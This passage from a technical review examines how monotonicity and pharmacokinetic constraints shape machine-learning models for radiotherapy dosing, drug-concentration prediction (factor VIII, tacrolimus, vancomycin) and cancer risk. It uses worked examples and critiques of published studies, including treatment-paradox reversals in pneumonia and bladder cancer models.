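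$$\text{error}(b) = \text{error}(\hat b) + (b - \hat b)^2 \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average dose. The error grows as $b$ moves up from $-2$, so the best slope that is not negative is exactly zero. The fit is the same whether the true slope is 0.1 or 10. The radiobiological formula avoids this because it specifies how much the absorbed dose rises as well as the direction.

### A curve with parameters from two networks

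ARCliDS first predicted outcomes with a single graph neural network, which treats the features as points in a graph and updates each one using the features linked to it. This network performed much better than an ordinary one but did not keep the required shape. For both cancers, the predicted risk of injury fell as the dose rose in example patients plotted in the supplement to the preprint *ARCliDS*, by Niraula, Sun and colleagues.

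A model could easily learn from the liver data that higher doses are less toxic, because the patients whose livers absorbed the most radiation had no liver toxicity, while patients with poor liver function were at risk at lower doses.

The replacement is a generalised logistic function of the absorbed dose,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{g - \mu}{T}\right)}.$$

One graph network supplies $\mu$, the absorbed dose at which the probability is 50%, and another supplies $T$, which sets how gradually the curve rises. Training updates one network while the other stays fixed, then swaps them. If $\mu$ and $T$ do not change with dose, the slope is

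$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial g} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T},$$

which is positive whenever $T$ is. The second network's last step is a sigmoid, so $T$ is always positive. Since $g$ rises with the prescribed dose, $p$ does too. (Both papers print the logistic function without the minus sign, which would make the probability fall, but their plots show it rising.)

Radiotherapy planners already use S-shaped curves with two parameters, but normally use the same parameter values for every patient. *Segmented jaw-locking in IMRT for upper thoracic esophageal cancer* (2026) uses a form of the Hill curve that gives a 50% chance of tumour control at 49.09 Gy, 73% at 55 Gy and 85% at 60 Gy. In ARCliDS, the curve can differ between patients.

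The data determine these personal curves only weakly, because each patient has one outcome at one dose. Suppose $g$ is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and a patient at 0.5 has a 73% chance of control. Both $\mu=0.4$, $T=0.1$ and $\mu=0.2$, $T=0.3$ fit, but at $g=0.2$ the first pair gives a 12% chance and the second 50%. As with the insulin records, the only way to choose between them is to compare the patient with others.

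### Gaps in the guarantee

The proof of monotonicity requires $\mu$ and $T$ to stay fixed as the dose varies. According to the supplement, however, both networks receive the patient's predicted state after the remaining fractions, which includes the absorbed dose. A higher dose could then raise $\mu$ more than $g$. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $\mu$ rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and $T$ stays at 0.1, the probability falls from 73% to 62%. Giving the networks only features that the remaining fractions cannot change would keep $\mu$ and $T$ fixed, as the proof requires. Niraula and colleagues plot rising curves for example patients but do not prove that every patient's curve rises.

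The design also requires every curve to be below 50% at the lowest absorbed dose in the data and above 50% at the highest, which is a stronger constraint than monotonicity. This follows because the supplement describes $g$ as scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the data, and $\mu$ as the output of a sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1. For liver toxicity, the predicted risk must therefore exceed 50% at doses where no patient was injured.

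### Accuracy and flat curves

Niraula and colleagues had complete records for 67 of 117 lung patients and 71 of 292 liver patients. They trained each model on 80% of these data and tested it on the rest. They repeated this for ten different splits, and the table gives the average AUC and its standard deviation.

| Outcome | Single network | Logistic curve with two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lung: tumour control | 0.77 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.15 |
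| Lung: injury | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.79 ± 0.17 |
| Liver: tumour control | 0.72 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.27 |
| Liver: injury | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between splits, so accuracy is no clear reason to prefer either model. AUC also measures how well a model ranks different patients, not different doses for the same patient.

The liver results are especially uncertain. Only one patient in the adaptive group had a tumour that was not controlled, and only seven had toxicity. The researchers added three patients from outside the group to obtain more treatment failures. The resulting curves were monotone but flatter than the researchers expected, which they attribute to having so few bad outcomes. The dose recommender could not reach its target of more than 90% control with less than 25% injury, so they lowered the target to more than 50% control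 with less than 50% injury.

### Were the recommended doses better?

The recommender learned from 10,000 synthetic patients produced by a generative network, and the researchers then applied it to the original patients. Its lung recommendations typically differed from the doctors' doses by 0.61 Gy per fraction with the logistic curves and 0.97 Gy with the single network. For the liver, the differences were 2.96 and 4.75 Gy.

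Agreement with doctors is a weak test, because the aim is to improve on their decisions. The researchers therefore also judged whether each recommendation changed the dose in the right direction. A recommendation counted as good if it raised the dose for a patient whose tumour had escaped control without injury, or lowered it for a patient who had been injured. Among lung patients with bad outcomes, 74% of recommendations were good with the logistic curves and 59% with the single network. The corresponding figures for liver patients were 30% and 10%.

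This test assumes that both curves rise, so it favours a model with that assumption built in. It also ignores the size of the change, so after a treatment failure, raising a fraction from 2 to 2.01 Gy counts as good, and so does raising it to 4 Gy. The outcome models had also been trained on these same patients.

The 2021 study did use outside data, from 174 lung patients in a multi-centre trial. Three versions of its recommender gave good recommendations for 41% to 45% of them, while 26% had a good outcome from the dose they actually received. Niraula and colleagues conclude from the training and outside data together that their system could improve decisions by at least about 10%. But their scoring rules never count a recommendation as bad for a patient who had a good outcome, so all the bad recommendations, 43% to 46% of all recommendations, went to the 74% of patients with bad outcomes.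 For about six in ten of those patients, compared with about one in three in the training data, the program failed to change the dose in the direction those rules count as right.

Neither study could test predictions at doses that a patient did not receive. The liver model covers fractions from 1 to 15 Gy, but its 71 patients are spread thinly over that range. The logistic formula largely determines the curve at doses that few patients received.

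A model can instead report its uncertainty where data are sparse. *Precision Radiotherapy via Information Integration of Expert Human Knowledge and AI Recommendation* (Sun, Niraula and colleagues, 2022) did this with Gaussian processes, using the same 67 lung patients. Far from the data, the predicted probabilities return to 50% with wide intervals. The doctor can see that these predictions are uncertain, but the method does not keep the curve rising with dose. The system keeps the doctor's dose unless its own dose gives significantly better simulated outcomes. This safeguard depends partly on the number of simulations, because with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Sun and colleagues also cut off every patient feature at its 70th percentile, so the model cannot learn how outcomes differ among the most heavily irradiated patients.

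### Doctors' responses and later work

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to choose doses for past patients before and after seeing ARCliDS's predictions. Nine doctors each assessed eight lung patients, and eight doctors each assessed nine liver patients, giving 144 decisions. They changed their dose in 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver ones.

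In several remarks on lung patients, doctors questioned why the predicted risk of injury barely changed over a wide range of doses, and why the error bars were so small. One doctor, seeing that a liver patient's predicted tumour control was nearly the same at every dose, suggested that the last two fractions might be unnecessary and reduced the planned dose from 7 to 4 Gy per fraction. Niraula and colleagues attribute the liver model's uniformly high predictions to its data, in which 95 of 99 tumours were controlled. With so few failures, the data cannot show whether a lower dose would have worked as well. The curve's slope had the required sign, but the curve was so flat that it could have led to undertreatment.

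The patients in this study came from the training data. Niraula and colleagues note that representative outside datasets are generally unavailable for this kind of treatment. In an abstract for the ESTRO (2026) conference, Laia Humbert-Vidan writes that many radiotherapy prediction models rely on small datasets from one institution and lack robust external validation.

*From LQ to AI-BED-Fx* (2026) reports a similar replacement in radiosurgery for arteriovenous malformations, which are tangles of abnormal blood vessels. Tree ensembles had adequate AUC, but their predictions oscillated as the dose rose, so the researchers used a monotone logistic model instead. They trained it on synthetic patients generated by a formula that was also logistic. A good fit therefore shows that the model can recover the formula, but checking whether the formula is right would require outcomes from real patients.

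## Drug concentrations at doses the patient has not had

Pharmacologists have long predicted drug concentrations with formulas, called compartment models. *A proof of concept reinforcement learning based tool* compares such a model to a set of interconnected tanks, with drug flowing between them and mixing instantly in each. If there is one tank of volume $V$ and a patient receives an injected dose $D$, the concentration $C$ follows

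$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -kC, \qquad C(0) = \frac{D}{V},$$

where $k$ is the elimination rate. The solution, $(D/V)e^{-kt}$, is proportional to the dose at every moment, whatever positive values $V$ and $k$ take. This is a much stronger constraint than monotonicity, because doubling the dose must exactly double the concentration.

Doctors who adjust a dose usually start from a few blood samples taken under the current one. They use these to estimate the patient's exposure, which is the area under the concentration curve between doses. If the exposure is above or below the target, they need to predict what it would be at a different dose, for which they have no samples because the patient has not taken it.

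An ordinary network that takes the dose as an additional input can predict concentrations poorly at doses the patient has not had. *Adoption of Machine Learning in Pharmacometrics* reports a test on real concentrations of the anticoagulant warfarin. The network reproduced absorption and early distribution reasonably well, but it still predicted warfarin in the blood at a dose of zero. A monotonicity constraint would not have prevented this, since the predicted concentration can be above zero at zero dose and still rise with dose. Extra training examples could teach the network that no dose means no drug, but not what each patient's concentration would have been after a different dose.

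*Deep compartment models* describes an earlier comparison in which a neural network predicted peak concentrations of the antibiotic gentamicin between 2.5 and 6.0 μg/mL with less bias than a conventional pharmacokinetic model. The conventional model was more accurate outside that range, where the network had no training data.

### Factor VIII: constraining the size of the response

People with haemophilia A lack factor VIII, a clotting protein, and inject it to prevent bleeding. *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations* (Janssen, Bennis and colleagues, 2024) combines a neural network with a two-tank model. The network receives patient characteristics such as weight, height and age, but not the dose. It predicts four parameters: the clearance (the volume of blood cleared of the drug per hour), the volumes of the two tanks and the flow between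 them. The dose enters the tank model's equations directly, so the predicted concentration is always proportional to it.

The direction of the response is therefore never in doubt, but its size depends on the four parameters. The basic network only keeps them positive. Janssen and colleagues tried three further constraints:

- Bounds keep each parameter within a plausible range, such as 0.3 to 7 litres for the main tank.
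- Shared values give all patients the same second volume and the same flow between tanks, because early blood samples are too rare to show how these differ between people.
- A multi-branch network uses a separate small network for each characteristic or chosen combination, connects it only to selected parameters and multiplies the results. This prevents the model from learning spurious interactions and lets users plot each effect.

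To test robustness, the researchers simulated factor VIII levels for 756 men, using body measurements from an American health survey. Each simulated man received 50 units per kg and gave samples about 4, 24 and 48 hours later. They trained each model on 20, 60 or 120 men, with 20 random selections of patients and five training runs per selection. They compared the predictions with the true curve over 72 hours and called a run divergent if its error was more than 1.5 times the median.

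The next table shows results for small networks that used weight, height and age. Errors are in units per decilitre (IU/dL). The second row gives results for an earlier method that only chooses sensible starting values for training.

| Constraint | Median error, 20 patients | Divergent runs, 20 patients | Median error, 120 patients | Divergent runs, 120 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 18% | 12.3 | 0% |
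| Starting values only | 15.3 | 6% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Bounds | 14.9 | 3% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Shared values | 13.9 | 0% | 12.3 | 1% |

With few patients, the constraints prevented most of the large failures but had little effect on the typical error. With 120 patients, they made almost no difference. The simulator gave every patient the same second volume and flow, so the shared-value constraint held exactly, which may have improved its results.

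The unconstrained networks often predicted the peak badly, because it comes before the first sample. They fitted all three measurements but predicted peaks as high as 1,340 IU/dL. For comparison, a 70 kg man given 3,500 units would peak at about 100 IU/dL if the volume were 3.5 litres. The bounds do not rule out such errors, since a volume of 0.3 litres would still allow a peak of almost 1,200 IU/dL, but in practice the constrained networks made less extreme predictions.

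Janssen and colleagues then used data from 69 real patients, each with three measurements after a single dose. The average error was 14.8 IU/dL for the unconstrained network, 14.1 with bounds, 13.9 with shared values and 13.0 for the multi-branch network. It was 13.7 for the best conventional model and 19.5 for a network that learned the dynamics without any compartments. The errors varied by about 2 to 3 IU/dL between test groups, so the order of the closer results is uncertain.

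No patient in this study contributed measurements at two doses, so accuracy at a new dose depends on the assumption that concentration is proportional to dose. The constraints also don't restrict the effects of patient characteristics. For a patient heavier than anyone in the training data, the learned clearance could rise or fall. Janssen and colleagues suggest encouraging monotonicity outside the range of the training data as future work.

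### Tacrolimus: learning the equations as well

Drug concentration is not always proportional to dose, and tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of transplanted organs, may be an example. In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) use neural networks to learn the pharmacokinetic equations. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, summarises the patient and the drug in a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. One network infers the starting state $z_0$ from the blood samples, another gives the state's rate of change, and a third converts the state into a concentration.

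What matters for dosing is where the dose enters. In the researchers' dose-shift model, a change from dose $d$ to dose $d'$ moves the starting state and nothing else:

$$z_0' = \gamma(d,d') \circ z_0 + \beta(d,d'), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = f(z).$$

Two small networks output $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The network $f$, which governs how the state then changes, does not take the dose as an input. This imitates a compartment model, where a dose adds drug to a compartment but does not change the patient's elimination parameters. If $f$ took the dose as an input, it could learn separate dynamics for each dose from the different patients who took it. However, the structure does not guarantee monotonicity, because the learned shift need not raise exposure when the dose rises.

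This model was trained on 100 simulated patients, each seen at two doses between 1 and 8 mg. From the samples taken at either visit, it had to predict the concentrations at both. It was then tested on 1,100 other simulated patients, using three samples at one dose to predict exposure at another. The standard method, Bayesian estimation, fits a population compartment model to the patient's samples. The table shows how many predictions came within 20% of the true exposure, the accepted margin for tacrolimus.

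| Method | Within 20%, current dose | Within 20%, alternative dose | Median error, alternative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-shift model | 80.4% | 67.5% | 13.2% |
| Bayesian estimation, linear elimination | 85.3% | 32.9% | 29.5% |
| Bayesian estimation, saturable elimination | 90.0% | 79.0% | 9.9% |
| Earlier neural ODE, trained on single visits | 77.0% | 10.3% | 60.4% |

The difference between 67.5% and 32.9% shows the effect of using the wrong equation. The simulator used saturable elimination, in which the body can remove the drug only up to a maximum rate, while the linear method assumed that elimination rises in proportion to concentration. With the right equation, the standard method was more accurate than the neural model. The linear method was also slightly more accurate than the neural model at the current dose, so a check at that dose would have led to the wrong choice.

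The earlier neural ODE instead predicted exposure that rose too little with dose. Doubling the dose raised its prediction by about 27% on average, compared with a true rise of about 170%. A model trained on single visits can infer exposure at the current dose from the samples, so it can fit those visits without learning how dose affects exposure. Training on two doses per patient corrected most of this, reducing the error at the alternative dose from 83.1% to 16.4% in one version of the dose-shift model. Moving the dose out of the learned dynamics improved accuracy by only about one further percentage point.

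### Why one regimen cannot reveal saturation

When a patient takes a drug regularly, the concentration settles at the level where daily elimination equals the daily dose $D$. With saturable elimination,

$$D = \frac{V_m C}{K_m + C}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \frac{K_m D}{V_m - D}.$$

Here $V_m$ is the largest amount the body can eliminate per day, and $K_m$ is the concentration at which it eliminates half that amount per day. *Prospective population pharmacokinetic study of tacrolimus in adult recipients* estimated typical values after liver transplantation of 6.1 mg per day for $V_m$ and 6.19 ng/mL for $K_m$. The next table uses these values to compare this model with a proportional model that is correct at 2 mg.

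| Daily dose (mg) | Proportional model (ng/mL) | Saturable model (ng/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 28.1 |

A doctor who used the proportional model to aim for 6 ng/mL would choose 4 mg. If elimination were saturable, that dose would produce almost twice the target concentration. Both curves are monotone, so checking that concentration rises with dose would not detect the error.

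Suppose a patient takes 4 mg a day and has a concentration of 11.8 ng/mL. This could be a typical patient with saturable elimination, or one whose elimination is linear but slow. Samples taken only at 4 mg can't distinguish the two explanations, but at 2 mg the first predicts 3.0 ng/mL and the second predicts 5.9 ng/mL.

Maurel and colleagues' second model, the dose-event model, made this mistake in simulation. It handles missed doses and schedule changes by splitting the latent state into drug coordinates, which each dose increases in proportion to its size, and physiology coordinates, which doses do not change. The researchers trained it on patients who each had a single regimen, of either 400 or 800 mg per dose. Saturation raised exposure in the 800 mg group more than proportionally, and the model attributed the excess to slower elimination in those patients. Its predictions of their exposure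 at 350 mg were too high by a median of 28%. A competing neural model had an error of 30%.

Routine records often show a patient under only one regimen, which limits what a model trained on them can establish about a new dose. Observing the same patient at several doses helps, but only within the range of those doses. Data from patients observed between 1 and 8 mg do not show what happens at 12 mg, where elimination might be much closer to its limit. Maurel and colleagues advise keeping recommendations within the training range. Errors can also occur below that range. At 0.25 mg, one version of the dose-event model predicted about twice the true exposure because it did not require the concentration to be zero in a patient without the drug.

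The dose-event model accurately predicted drug concentrations at one dose above its training range. For a first dose of 1,200 mg, its median error was 7.5%, compared with 91.0% for the competing model. But the simulation used linear elimination, so adding each dose in proportion to its size was still correct at 1,200 mg.

As with insulin, the dose in routine records also depends on the patient. The researchers imitated this by giving the higher dose mainly to simulated patients who eliminated the drug quickly, again with linear elimination. Exposure was then similar in the higher-dose and lower-dose groups, so the dose appeared to have little effect. The competing model learned a response to dose about half as strong as the true one, although its fit to the training regimens barely changed. The dose-event model retained about 80% of the true response. It infers each patient's physiology from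 concentrations divided by the dose, without receiving the dose itself. When the researchers supplied the dose for this inference as well, the model's response also fell to about half the true one.

Tests on real patients are necessarily less direct. Maurel and colleagues predicted exposure at the next clinic visit for 32 kidney transplant recipients, after further training on the other patients' visits. In the 51 cases where the dose had changed by at least 20%, the median error was 22.4% for the dose-shift model, 25.5% for Bayesian estimation and 23.4% for assuming that exposure had not changed. Doctors had mostly lowered the dose while the patients' elimination was also slowing, so the two changes partly cancelled out. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well any of the methods predicts the effect of the dose alone. It is also uncertain whether tacrolimus elimination saturates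 in real patients, because dose adjustment can create the same pattern in monitoring records.

The model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. In the simulation, its nominal 95% intervals for exposure at an alternative dose contained the true value for only 46% of patients.

### A machine-checked limit on vancomycin

Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) proved in *Vancomycert* that a network choosing the doses cannot push the concentration above a safe limit, $C_{\text{safe}}$, if a compartment model describes the patient correctly. They did not try to predict the concentration more accurately.

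The network receives the current concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and recommends a dose every 12 hours. Let $f(c)$ be its dose at concentration $c$. The theorem says that for every starting concentration from 0 to $C_{\text{safe}}$, every number of doses and every time $t$,

$$\text{total concentration from the doses at time } t \;\le\; C_{\text{safe}}.$$

It also assumes that the interval between doses is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak concentration.

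The proof joins the network and the drug model through one inequality. In a one-compartment model of an oral drug, a dose $D$ on its own produces a peak of $mD$, where the constant $m$ depends on the absorption rate, the elimination rate and the volume. The network must satisfy

$$c + m f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}}, \qquad 0 \le c \le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

If the concentration limit is 20 mg/L and every 100 mg adds 2 mg/L at its peak, a patient already at 12 mg/L may receive at most 400 mg. This caps the dose but does not impose the monotone constraint that a higher concentration never leads to a higher dose. The network could still recommend 100 mg at 5 mg/L and 300 mg at 12 mg/L.

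The inequality is linear in the network's input and output, so Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, can check it in much the same way as the earlier searches for wrong-signed insulin responses. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the rest by induction. By the time of each new dose, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the concentration they contribute can only fall from its current value $c$. The new dose adds at most $m f(c)$, and the total stays within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose. A language called Vehicle translates one specification for both programs. Rocq accepts the solver's result as an axiom, so a bug in the solver or the translation could invalidate the proof.

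### Patients outside the proof

The solver checks the inequality for patients within these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 89 years |
| Weight | 50 to 100 kg |
| Temperature | 36.5 to 40 °C |
| White blood cells | 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre |
| Vancomycin concentration | 0 to $C_{\text{safe}}$ |

The guarantee does not apply to someone who weighs 45 kg or has a temperature of 40.5 °C. The network would still produce a dose, which might be unsafe. Sirman and colleagues describe no fallback for these patients, such as sounding an alarm or handing the decision to a doctor.

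A successful course of antibiotics could also take a patient outside the range the proof covers, because many healthy adults have fewer than 7,500 white blood cells per microlitre. This did not happen in the simulated training data because the software kept temperature and white cell count within fixed limits.

Software could protect more patients by capping every recommended dose at $(C_{\text{safe}} - c)/m$. This built-in constraint would make the inequality hold at any age, weight, temperature or white cell count, without a solver. A patient already above the limit would get no drug until the concentration fell below it.

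Both this rule and the published proof require the correct value of $m$. Suppose a patient is at 10 mg/L, the limit is 20 mg/L and the network chooses the largest permitted dose. If the patient's volume of distribution is half the assumed value, the dose adds 20 mg/L instead of 10, and the concentration can approach 30. Such differences are common. In *Population pharmacokinetics of vancomycin in patients with liver dysfunction*, volume varied between patients by about 79% before adjustment for their characteristics, which would put roughly one patient in six below half the typical value.

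The solver's check uses one fixed volume for all weights from 50 to 100 kg. The simulator that produced the training data adjusted the volume for weight and age, but that adjustment would have made the inequality non-linear. A hospital could repeat the check with constants estimated for an individual patient, and the guarantee would then depend on those estimates.

The theorem's total also leaves out any vancomycin that was in the blood before the first dose. Suppose that at the second dose, 6 mg/L of this earlier vancomycin remains, along with 5 mg/L from the first dose. The theorem's formula passes only the 5 mg/L to the network, which may then add up to 15 mg/L, so the true concentration could exceed the limit of 20 mg/L. A device that measured the full 11 mg/L would avoid this.

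The drug model is also simplified. It describes an oral dose, but hospitals give vancomycin through a vein to treat severe infections, as in *Population Pharmacokinetics and Dosing Simulation of Vancomycin Administered by Continuous Injection*. Sirman and colleagues built their network to demonstrate the method and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. A network that recommended almost no drug for every patient would pass the same safety check.

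### Free monotone curves and mechanistic ones

A free monotone curve requires knowing only the direction of the response. *Addressing the Cold-Start Problem for Personalized Combination Drug Screening* (2025) uses this approach for laboratory tests of drugs that kill cancer cells. Its network predicts a change for each step up in dose, takes the absolute value of each change, and adds them together. It needs no equation for how the drugs work, but it covers only a fixed list of doses. It also assumes more than direction, because the network divides each curve by its final value, which makes every curve end at exactly 1 at the highest dose before a smoothing step.

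A mechanistic model can predict a specific concentration at an unseen dose because it assumes much more than a shape constraint does. The designer must choose the number of compartments, how the drug enters and whether elimination saturates, and must estimate the parameters. The model can then guarantee zero concentration in a patient without the drug and predict the effects of missed or repeated doses.

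In the earlier tacrolimus table, the monotone constraint and the proportional mechanism fail in different ways. Given 3.0 ng/mL at 2 mg, a monotone curve guarantees only that the concentration at 4 mg is at least 3.0. That is true whether or not elimination saturates, but a network that stayed flat at 3.0 would satisfy it and be far too low. The proportional mechanism predicts exactly 6.0, but the true value is 11.8 if elimination saturates. Saturation would also undermine the vancomycin proof, because successive doses would accumulate to more than the sum of their separate curves, and the actual concentration could exceed the proven limit.

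Xu, Ruan and Jiang (2026) review studies from 2019 to 2026 in *From time-series deep learning to physics-constrained population pharmacokinetics*. They conclude that mechanistic constraints consistently improve extrapolation, with modest gains on data like the training data, but warn that strictly enforcing a wrong mechanism can do more harm than using a flexible model. A wrong mechanism is easier to detect when patients have taken more than one dose. On the 100 tacrolimus training patients, a standard statistical comparison clearly favoured saturable over linear elimination.

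Shape constraints can also help when the designer knows that elimination may saturate but does not trust a particular equation for it. Xu and colleagues describe a model that keeps one compartment and uses a network only for absorption. A designer could similarly use a network $E(C)$ for the amount eliminated per day at concentration $C$, and constrain it to be increasing and concave. Both linear and saturable elimination have this shape. At a steady concentration, the daily dose $D$ equals $E(C)$, so $C$ must be an increasing and convex function of the dose.

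If a patient's concentration is 3.0 ng/mL at 2 mg and 6.0 ng/mL at 3 mg, convexity requires at least 9.0 ng/mL at 4 mg. This excludes the 8.0 ng/mL that the proportional rule would predict from the 3 mg concentration, and allows the saturable model's 11.8 ng/mL. But the constraint sets no upper limit at 4 mg, so it could not show that the dose is safe.

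## Cancer risk models that learned worse disease means lower risk

A shape constraint can also require that predicted risk not fall as disease severity, such as tumour stage, increases. In medical records, however, patients with worse disease sometimes have better outcomes because doctors treat them more intensively. This effect, called the treatment paradox, makes a marker of severe disease look protective.

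The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one of the simple rules a program learned from the records was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there was so effective. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

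| | Risk of death, ordinary care | Risk of death, intensive care | Share given intensive care | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Asthma | 20% | 7% | 95% | 7.7% |

Asthma raises the risk under either kind of care, but patients with asthma have a lower recorded risk. A hospital that used the recorded risks to decide whom to send home would choose the patients with asthma, and 20% of them would die.

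In general, let $r_0(s)$ be the risk at severity $s$ under ordinary care, $r_1(s)$ the risk under intensive care, and $\pi(s)$ the share of patients who get intensive care. The recorded risk is

$$R(s) = r_0(s) - \pi(s)\,[r_0(s) - r_1(s)].$$

It falls as severity rises if the second term, the risk that intensive care removes, grows faster than the first.

The most accurate models in the pneumonia project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and the networks could then have rated them safe to send home. They chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

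Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with an additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and sums the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of features. A doctor can plot and edit every curve. This model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and it too had learned that asthma was protective. It had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed.

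Setting the asthma curve to zero gives patients with asthma an average predicted risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls this edit conservative because their true risk may well be above average. An expert could instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the records provide little evidence of how large the increase should be.

### A test for reversed directions

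*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) looks systematically for such reversals in bladder cancers that have not reached the muscle, which often return after surgery. Stage Ta tumours stay in the bladder's lining, T1 tumours have grown into the layer beneath, and carcinoma in situ (Tis) is a flat, aggressive form. The data came from BOXIT, a trial at 51 British sites. Of the 435 patients analysed, 153 had a recurrence. The rate was 45.1% for Ta tumours, 28.4% for T1 and 18.8% for Tis, the opposite of the order guidelines suggest.

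The researchers trained XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees, on 18 features. Published risk systems imply that higher values of seven of these features should not lower the risk. In the counterfactual direction test, the researchers changed one of the seven features for each patient to the next-worse value found in the data, held everything else fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. They repeated this over 50 cross-validation splits. The table gives the results for the unconstrained model.

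| Feature made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 |

With monotonicity constraints on all seven features, predicted risk never fell as disease worsened. Logistic regression, a simpler model, also learned to predict lower risk for worse disease. Its weight on carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 splits, and its weight on stage was negative in 41.

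These reversals probably have more than one cause. In the training data, recurrence became more common as the number of tumours rose, but the model predicted the opposite. Overfitting is a likely reason, because by a standard formula a model with 18 predictors needs about 1,454 patients. For stage, however, the constraint overrides a pattern in the data.

Abbas and colleagues think the treatment paradox produced that pattern, but they could not confirm it because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity that was independent enough of severity. They did rule out the possibility that the pattern came from excluding 37 patients who had no recurrence but less than two years of follow-up. Stage looked just as protective when they put these patients back.

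The direction test has a weakness that also affected tests on insulin doses. The model receives carcinoma in situ twice, as the tumor category Tis and as a separate feature. If the test changes a patient's category from T1 to Tis but leaves the separate feature at "absent", it describes a patient who cannot exist.

### Why the usual checks missed it

The constraints barely changed the AUC, which was 0.718 without them and 0.723 with them (p = 0.47). Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, did not reveal the reversal either. The raw predictions were somewhat too high overall. After a standard correction, their calibration slope was the ideal 1.00, but the reversal remained. Such a correction applies the same increasing function to every prediction, so it cannot change which of two patients has the higher predicted risk. Also, if T1 patients in the trial had fewer recurrences,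 low predictions for them are well calibrated.

The third usual check is a SHAP plot. SHAP divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features, and the plot ranks features by the average size of their contributions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. Stage and carcinoma in situ were never among the ten features shown. Checking the sign of the SHAP values would have revealed the problem. When Abbas and colleagues correlated each patient's stage with its contribution to the prediction, the correlation was −0.85 for the unconstrained model and +0.88 for the constrained one.

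### How the constraint silenced stage

A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tumour is wider than 3 cm, and assigns one value to each group. Boosting adds many small trees, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To stop risk from falling as diameter increases, XGBoost rejects any question that would give wider tumours a lower value. If it accepts a question that gives narrower tumours 0.2 and wider ones 0.6, later questions in that tree cannot raise the narrower group above the midpoint of 0.4 or lower the wider group below it. Every tree is therefore monotone in diameter, and so is their sum.

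This constraint is built in, but as with other tree ensembles, the curve is flat beyond the training data because the trees only split at thresholds within the training range.

The same rule is why the constrained model hardly used stage. T1 patients had fewer recurrences than Ta patients, so most questions about stage would have given T1 the lower value, and the software had to reject them. By average SHAP contribution, stage typically ranked 17th of the 18 features, grade 15th and carcinoma in situ last. Abbas and colleagues write that the constraint "silences" these features rather than reorienting them.

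Isotonic regression on stage alone would do the same, replacing all three recurrence rates with the overall rate of 35.2%, because the rates fall as stage rises. This parallels the radiotherapy example, where the best permitted slope was zero.

### Whether a silenced risk factor is safe

Abbas and colleagues consider it correct for the model to show no stage effect. They argue that this is safer than a reversed effect, in which a more advanced stage lowers predicted risk, because a protective effect created by treatment will disappear in a clinic that assigns treatment differently.

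The objection is that the reversed effect may be correct for patients who receive the same care as those in the trial. The next table compares the two models, simplified to predict from stage alone. Its last row is invented.

| | Ta | T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with stage as learned | 45% | 28% |
| Prediction with stage silenced | 35% | 35% |
| Actual recurrence, same care as in the trial | 45% | 28% |
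| Actual recurrence, less intensive care for T1 | 45% | 60% |

Under the trial's care, removing the effect of stage makes the predictions 10 points too low for Ta patients and 7 points too high for T1 patients. In the clinic with less intensive care, it reduces the error for T1 patients from 32 points to 25, and the model no longer ranks them below Ta patients. But it still predicts a 35% risk for T1 patients there when their real risk is 60%, which is hardly safe.

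Which model is better therefore depends on how the clinic uses it. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the original pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually receive. But the model needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

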